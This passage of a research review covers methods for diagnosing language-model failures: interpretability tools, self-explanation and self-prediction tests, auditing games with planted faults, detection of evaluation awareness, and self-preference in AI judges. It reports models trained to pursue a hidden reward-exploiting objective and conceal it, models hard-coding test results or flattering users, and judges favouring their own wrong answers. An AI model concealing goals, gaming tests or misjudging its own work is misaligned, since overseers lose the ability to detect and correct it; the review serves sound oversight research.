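| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings.

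The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value in the description of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma chose xqc because he is a famous streamer, and that the default didn't matter. With only the transcript, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

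The descriptions helped in other cases. Gemma misread a piece of code, `*&a5`, as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, when it was a by-product of the program that had reconstructed the code. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization but never the reconstruction. Opus correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake if it saw the code by itself.

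The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but failed to connect them. Among 479 true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three. The same kinds of tools have done better at finding faults that researchers trained into a model. The prediction test also excluded tools that change the activations, because using one to make a prediction would be close to running the experiment itself.

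### Explanations from the target and from Opus

Self-explanations did no better than the tools. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their unexpected behaviour and gave the explanations to five readers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The explanations gave the readers no advantage over the transcript alone. The researchers then trained the Qwen models on reports from CHIVE investigations. The new explanations helped the weaker readers, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled the stronger readers.

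Another test compares a self-explanation directly with an explanation from a different model. It used posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added at the end. In half the cases the opinion had changed the target's verdict, and in the other half the target would have agreed with the user anyway. When the researchers asked why the target had reached its verdict, the explanations named the user's opinion at these rates:

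| Explainer of Qwen3.5-397B's verdict | When the opinion had changed it | When the opinion had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained on CHIVE reports | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |

The untrained model never named the opinion and Opus always did, so neither model's explanations indicated whether the opinion had mattered. Opus did better on exam questions with planted cues, where it attributed the answer to the cue in 91% of cases where the cue had changed the answer and 36% of cases where it had not. An outside model may be more likely to name an embarrassing cause, but it can also settle on the most conspicuous one.

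Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models could suggest the causes of four odd behaviours without seeing any activations. Other researchers had already explained these behaviours, which included Claude replying in Russian to English prompts, with a natural-language autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 listed the published cause, faulty training data, first in nine out of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three out of ten.

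### Whether a model can predict itself better than others can

An explanation can fail because the model lacks self-knowledge or because it describes what it knows badly. Asking the model to predict its own behaviour reduces the second problem. Binder, Chua and colleagues devised the standard test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned two models on examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour on new tasks better than the second model does, it may be using information that the examples don't contain.

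The questions were about small properties of an answer that the model hadn't written. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its response would be if it continued the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

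Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally computing the answer it would give and then the property in question. A model can't compute a whole film review before producing its first word, which would explain why the models could not predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a review they would write or the name of a story's main character.

On the task closest to diagnosis, Llama predicted its own behavior no better than another model did. The researchers trained models to predict whether Llama would be swayed by a hint or by a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

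Others dispute what the positive result means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself. The researchers who raised it found that being the same model gave no advantage beyond that similarity. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) likewise warns that a difference in training data between two models could produce the gap without any introspection. If similarity is the explanation, a very similar model might predict the failed model's behavior nearly as well as the failed model can.

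In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of privileged access must not be solvable from the input alone. They re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its activations. A simple classifier given only the input, before Llama had processed it, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

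They accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but not as evidence that a model monitors its own internal states. Whether the model monitors itself matters less to an investigator, who can use an accurate prediction either way.

### Later versions of the test

Karvonen and colleagues applied Binder's test to CHIVE claims about the effects of prompt edits. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen and, separately, on claims about Llama. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held in reverse. All four trained models matched or nearly matched Opus 4.8, which only read the transcripts.

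Belinda Li and colleagues earlier found a self-prediction advantage for the same two models in a planted-hint experiment. Karvonen and colleagues do not know why their result differs. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it may take more training to appear when prompts are varied, because each model must first learn how the target generally behaves.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of self-knowledge with nine kinds of question. Models predicted, for instance, whether an edit would change their answer, how often their code would use a certain feature, or how likely they were to answer correctly. The researchers scored each model by how far it beat a simple rule based on its overall behaviour. Without this baseline, a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits could score 95% by always predicting no change.

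Current models beat the simple rule overall but made some basic errors. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, both models answered 622 in at least nine of ten attempts. But when shown the edited prompt and asked whether it would change their answer, both predicted that it would not.

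Training with rewards for correct self-predictions improved the scores of three models from different families but did not consistently make each model the best predictor of itself. Zeng and colleagues found that a stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. However, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting themselves when they estimated how likely an edit was to change the answer. The researchers conclude that the explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

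The strongest recent evidence for privileged access comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The paper gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the model's behaviour as an assistant. It trained the observer on questions whose answers could be checked against that behaviour, then tested whether the observer could recognize lies, flattery and cheating in transcripts. The observer reached an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models from other developers, trained on the same data about Qwen, reached only 0.684 and 0.647.

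That gap probably overstates the value of privileged access. A different outside model, which was not trained on Qwen's behaviour, scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. The training may therefore have worked poorly for the two larger models, and 0.828 is the fairer comparison for the observer's 0.907. When the observer and an outside model, GLM-5.3, both wrote out their reasoning first, they scored almost the same (0.823 and 0.822).

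The tests also required only a judgment of whether the assistant had misbehaved, so they measured how well failures were detected more than how well they were explained. They covered one target model, and the test for cheating on coding tasks had just 40 examples.

### Why the results differ

The studies set different tasks, which accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Study | Task | Trained for the task? | Advantage for the model itself |
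|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict a small property of a short answer | Yes | 13 to 17 points between Llama 70B and GPT-4o |
| Binder and colleagues | Predict being swayed by a hint or follow-up | Yes | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain a decision about a case with listed features | No | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict the effect of an edit in an open conversation | Yes | None |
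| Zeng and colleagues | Predict how likely an edit is to change an answer | Yes | In one pair of models but not another |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Recognize misbehaviour in a transcript | Yes | 0.08 AUROC over an untrained outsider, 0.22 or more over trained ones |

The advantage is clearest when the model can compute its whole answer before it has to reply. Predicting the effect of an edit is harder because the model has to work out its responses with and without the edit, then compare them. In an open conversation, each response may be hundreds of words long. If the advantage comes from self-simulation, it should be weaker in these cases, which most resemble real diagnosis.

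The difference between short decisions and open conversations may also explain why untrained self-explanations helped readers in Mayne's study but not in CHIVE. A patient's record contains only a few features, so an explanation that includes the important ones covers most of what could change. A long prompt contains far more possible causes, and an explanation may omit the one that an edit removes. Karvonen and colleagues also chose unexpected behaviour, which a plausible general account is more likely to get wrong.

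Training complicates the comparison because the examples that teach a model to predict itself can also teach another model the target's habits. Before training, Binder's models predicted themselves about as poorly as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Any introspective access they had was of little use until they had seen thousands of examples. Ordinary self-explanations come from models without such training, so a trained model's success is weak evidence of how far to trust them.

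The explainer's strength can also outweigh a small advantage from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations did better than explanations from even stronger models, but only by a few points, and the other models were explaining their own answers. In Zeng's tests, the stronger model could do better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. It cites several negative results, including a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than at predicting other models'.

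Some apparent self-knowledge may come from a model's reasoning trace (its chain of thought). In Mayne's study, a reasoning model could have used its trace when it explained itself, whereas the other model had only its own reasoning. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write such traces, had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 points. An investigator with the full transcript can give the trace to another model. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their prediction test on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning visible. A predictor that read only the transcript had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the test without the reasoning, although the two tests used different claims.

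## What reading a model's internals adds

A transcript contains only what a model read and wrote. To produce its output, the model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Llama-3.1-8B has about 4,000 activations per token at each layer. Interpretability tools either translate activations into something readable or alter them to see how the output changes.

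| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for one token at one layer | A short list of active features, each with a strength and a label |
| Activation oracle | Activations for one or more tokens, plus a question | An answer in words |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Activations for one token at one layer | A description, usually four or five short passages |
| Activation patching | Two prompts, and a chosen token and layer | The model's answer after the change |

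### How the four tools work

A single number among the activations rarely means anything by itself. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have numbers for, so each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It converts the activations into a code and then rebuilds them from it. The code has far more entries than the activations (about 131,000 per layer in one set for Llama-3.1-8B), but training penalizes using more than a few at once. Each set of activations therefore becomes a sum of a few components, called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts.

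Features come without names, so a person or a model labels each one by looking at the texts where it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Developers then score the label by how well it predicts where else the feature will be active. The OpenAI researchers who automated this process warned that a label can score well by describing something that only tends to accompany what the feature responds to, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat the warning in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

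An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give this copy a prompt that contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive. (Karvonen also led the CHIVE study.) At each placeholder, they add the target's activations to the oracle's own:

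h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

In the formula, h stands for the oracle's activations, v for the target's, and ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector. The formula scales v to the length of h, so activations from any layer have comparable strength. The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

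An oracle can also answer without learning anything from the activations that a reader couldn't get from the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. Vague answers are another problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

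A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the target model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations in place of a word and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activations. The researchers train both to minimize the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, and report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

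FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activations)

Always guessing the mean would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can contain enough information to identify a set of activations while misdescribing what they do. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction score doesn't even require the text to be readable. To make it readable, they first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They found that deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. They also found that claims about broad themes, and claims that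 recur across neighbouring tokens, are more likely to be true.

More training may not fix this. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased with training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, working with Claude models, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

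Matching a model's activations is also different from matching its behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* tests whether editing activations alone can reproduce the effect of a changed prompt. In one small model, edits trained to match the outputs recovered 47.8% of the output distribution, by the paper's measure, while edits trained to match the activations recovered only 20.4%.

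Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another prompt to see whether its answer changes. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". An investigator runs the model on "Rome is the capital of" and saves the activations for one token at one layer, then reruns the Paris prompt with the saved activations substituted at the same token and layer. If the answer changes to "Italy", the activations there helped determine it. Patching is the only one of the four tools that tests a cause directly, but it requires a suitable second prompt and some idea of which activations to replace.

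The other tools can supply that idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active from the original problem onwards and outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, with no sign that it had planned to deceive.

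The researchers also used edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The researchers see this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added activations may simply have had the same effect as a new instruction penalizing even numbers. If so, the experiment shows that some internal state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief.

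### Whether a model reads its own activations best

Oracles and natural-language autoencoders start as copies of the target model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a copy really does this work better than a different model. They trained explainers to answer three types of question:

- What kinds of text make this feature active? If the feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
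- If an investigator patches the activations at this token and these layers, does the model's answer change, and to what?
- If someone removes a hint from the prompt, does the answer change, and to what?

The researchers first found the correct answers with existing methods (automated labelling, patching, and rerunning the model without the hint). They then fine-tuned each explainer to make those answers as probable as possible. An explainer trained this way learns to predict the result of a test that someone could run directly.

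Most of the experiments on features used Llama-3.1-8B as the target. An AI judge scored each description of a new feature out of 100 by comparing it with a reference label. The researchers also tried whole sets of activations, which have no reference labels. The score for these is a correlation, multiplied by 100, that measures how well the description predicts which words produce similar activations.

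| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No explainer: label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than the target and represents text with different activations, so the researchers trained a conversion from the target's activations to the larger model's. The larger model scored 63.9 when the conversion started from random values. It scored 74.1 in the aligned version, where the researchers first trained the conversion to produce activations close to the larger model's own for the same text.

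The scores reported by Li and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that models have privileged access to their own internals. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with different weights, described Llama-3.1-8B's features at least as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, and the small differences among the three 8B Llama models on this test could be due to chance. All the explainers received the same activations, but the weaker ones apparently lacked a good way to read them. For the 70B model, the researchers could supply much of what was missing.

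A developer could therefore use an earlier version or close relative of a failed model to read the failed model's activations, and might lose little by doing so. A model from another company is at a disadvantage, which grows on unfamiliar material. On whole activations, Qwen3-8B did worse than looking up the most similar known feature. Some of this disadvantage may be avoidable, because Qwen's conversion also started from random values and the researchers didn't try aligning it first.

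Qwen3-8B was the target for the other two types of question. After training, Qwen predicted the result of patching exactly in 64.0% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 54.1%. The gap was wider for removed hints, at 83.4% to 58.1%. The hint task doesn't involve passing activations between models, so a poor conversion can't explain Llama's lower score there. Qwen may have been simulating its own answer, which is feasible when the answer is a single letter. Without training, Qwen got 5.0% of the patching questions and 8.9% of the hint questions exactly right, so an investigator could not have relied on it for either kind.

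### Audits of models with planted faults

Finding out what is wrong with a model takes much more than describing a feature. To test the whole investigation, researchers train a model to have a known fault and ask someone who doesn't know about it to find it. Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of auditing game in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted would be rated highly by the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Three of four human teams discovered the objective.

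The researchers gave the model the objective in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the motive behind all these biases, so noticing the chocolate is not enough.

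Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had a natural-language autoencoder and in less than 3% when it had only other tools. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, including the chocolate, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. The natural-language autoencoder had an advantage in this test because the researchers had built it from the faulty model, which had already learned about the fictional study. When they trained it on a later layer, its descriptions still mentioned particular biases but no longer mentioned the reward model.

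Testing tools on one faulty model can't show which of them work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 faulty models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter the user or promote themselves. Others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or write code that passes impossible tests by hard-coding the expected results. The main set consists of versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

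An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

The most useful additional tools were ways of prompting the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, the model continues text outside the chat format. In the assisted versions, a second model generates many varied prompts for the agent.

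| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| No added tool | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering adds activations associated with honest answers while the model responds. It was the worst tool overall because the altered model often confessed to misbehaviour it didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads.

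The tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. They helped most when models had learned the behaviour from invented documents and received the less effective training against confession. For these models, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When the behaviour came from example conversations instead, success stayed at about 34%. With the more effective training against confession, the tools lowered success by nearly 4 percentage points.

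Results in individual cases were sometimes much better than these averages. In one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without help, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It found the behaviour in 15 attempts with assisted prefilling, which doesn't require access to activations.

A tool that produces good evidence by itself may still not help an agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Some agents hardly used their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. Other agents relied on a tool too much. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found. Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence.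 For the model that hard-coded test results, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

### How the method of planting a fault affects the audit

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined whether the training that plants a fault also determines how easy the fault is to find. ("Model organism" is a common name for a model with a planted fault.) They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to each have one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training examples contained only the choice of answer, so the researchers had not directly taught the models any reasoning they wrote when told to think step by step.

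An AI auditor investigated the 163 versions that had clearly acquired their bias. When it could only question a model, it succeeded mostly on models that often stated the bias in their chain of thought (ρ = 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). This correlation may partly reflect differences between the three biases, since the auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All the interpretability tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find.

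Training can also damage a model in ways that affect how well the tools work. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely next words, to 19 models in which other researchers had planted harmless quirks. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (ρ = 0.76). The pattern was less consistent in their own medical models. The lens revealed more in models with the racial bias if they had kept their medical accuracy, but less in models with the gender bias if they had kept their conversational ability. A tool's score on planted faults therefore depends partly on how carefully researchers made the faulty models.

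### Planted faults and natural behaviour

Interpretability tools have clear successes on faults that researchers planted. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle, a tool that reads activations, on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. But in the CHIVE study, where the behaviour had arisen naturally, the same kinds of tool did not improve predictions.

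The CHIVE researchers' explanation is that a planted fault activates concepts that are absent from the text, so an investigator can succeed by looking for them. If the secret word is "moon" and nothing in the conversation concerns the moon, that concept stands out. When Gemma misread `randomNum`, however, the misleading names were already in the prompt, so an investigator who found "maximum" and "minimum" among the active concepts would have learned nothing new.

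The tools in CHIVE also showed which concepts were present, but rarely showed that one had caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the causal connection may not be in the activations, so finding it would require access to the weights or to the pathways between features. The connection may also be in the activations but not detectable with current tools.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked the question again to see whether the mark had caused the error. An AI judge then tried to work this out from a description of Qwen's activations at the mark.

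The judge's accuracy improved only during the first 100 steps of the autoencoder's training. Giving the autoencoder activations from more layers and earlier tokens didn't improve the judge's accuracy, although these changes improved most of the autoencoder's other scores. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Their test concerned what had caused the error. An earlier version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues was easier in one respect, because it tested whether the marks pointed to correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

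For other kinds of information, the training objective may be the problem. Descriptions of how Qwen was solving a maths problem became less informative over long training, even as the reconstructions improved. A description that repeats the context can help reconstruction more than one that mentions a method of calculation, so training may gradually favour repetition.

Investigators also face different problems in the two kinds of study. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents had trouble coming up with the right hypothesis but could easily check one. For odd behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues expect guessing a hypothesis to be easier than checking it. Both can be correct. An auditor in AuditBench starts with no symptom and has to search everything a model might do, so a stray concept in the activations is a valuable lead. Someone diagnosing a known failure usually has several plausible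 causes already and needs a way to choose between them, such as a counterfactual edit. Reading activations has not so far provided one.

Even when a tool recovers hidden information, a stronger model may be able to find it without the tool. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, which suggests that its activations contained more information than it could report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Investigators can use a stronger model in this way when they study a small one, but not when they study the most capable model available.

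### Questions that no prompt edit can settle

Reading activations may be more useful when an investigator can't isolate a possible cause by editing the prompt. For example, if a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so, the investigator can't remove that suspicion from the prompt and leave everything else unchanged.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. According to Anthropic, this happened on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of the runs in a test of destructive actions, where the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

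Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they added activations associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted them. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic also tended to lower it. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The percentages are also unreliable as absolute figures. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the relevant passage often fell outside the 50 tokens.

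Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that asking the model whether it thought it was in a test, though simpler, could lead it to reread the conversation and reach a new conclusion. The answer would also depend on the model's honesty, while a verbalizer uses only the activations from the original response. They add that a probe, a model trained to detect such awareness from activations, might do the same job with less compute.

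## How models judge their own work

A model can't explain a mistake that it doesn't recognize as one. Developers often leave this recognition to the model that did the work. Coding agents review their own changes before submitting them, and assistants decide whether their own next action is safe. Three effects can distort such reviews:

| Effect | What the model does | What the experiment changes | What it holds fixed |
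|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Chooses its own answer over another model's when its own is no better | Who wrote the answer | The question and, ideally, the quality of the answers |
| Self-attribution bias | Rates an action more favourably when it appears as the model's own | Where the action appears in the conversation | The action |
| Self-correction blind spot | Corrects an error in someone else's text but not the identical error in its own | Where the error appears in the conversation | The error |

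Only self-preference involves comparing different texts, so only there can a real difference in quality look like bias.

### Self-preference and quality

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognize its own text. In their tests on news summaries, models that were better at recognizing their own work also favoured it more. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't require recognition. They suggested that models give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they can predict well, and that a model's own text qualifies because it consists of words to which the model assigned high probability.

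Neither finding shows that models are wrong to prefer their own answers. A strong model judging its answers against those of a much weaker one should choose its own nearly every time, because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated bias from quality by using maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and coding tasks, all of which have verifiable answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others and saw each pair in both orders. The informative cases are those in which exactly one answer is correct.

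In such cases on the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. If a judge's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 cases and it always chooses that answer, it will be right 96% of the time but miss all four of its errors. Those four are the only cases that need a diagnosis, so a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will spot its own failures.

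Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that got a question wrong may have misunderstood it and might then pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge votes for those just as often, authorship isn't the reason for its choice.

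The table shows some of their results. The researchers averaged the probability of each vote instead of counting final verdicts, which is one reason their figures differ from those of Chen and colleagues.

| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over support for another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
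| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge questions | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Across 16 models and 9 datasets, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The last row comes from a rerun of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. In it, GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones, although this result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior. Some large models kept a substantial preference for their own answers, but the figure for Qwen2.5-72B on maths is based on only 20 wrong answers.

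The control also affects which judge an investigator should choose. If a judge accepts its own wrong answer mainly because the question is too hard for it, the investigator needs a judge that can answer the question, and whether that judge is related to the failed model matters less.

The two studies had different results on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more when they reasoned. Roytburg's team used ordinary models told to think step by step, whereas the lowest rates in the earlier study came from models trained to write long chains of thought.

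### Preference for related models

A developer could ask another of its own models to review the work. That helps less if models also favour their relatives. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared scores from nine models with those of trained human raters on 5,364 answers. In simplified form, their regression is:

judge's score = a + b × human score + s (if the judge wrote the answer) + f (if a relative wrote it)

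A judge model shows self-preference if it scores its own answers higher than answers from unrelated models that humans rated equally. It shows family preference if it does the same for answers from related models. Suppose a judge's score is 0.8 times the human rating, plus 0.25 if the answer is its own. If human raters give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to one from an unrelated model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and those of other models in their families. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

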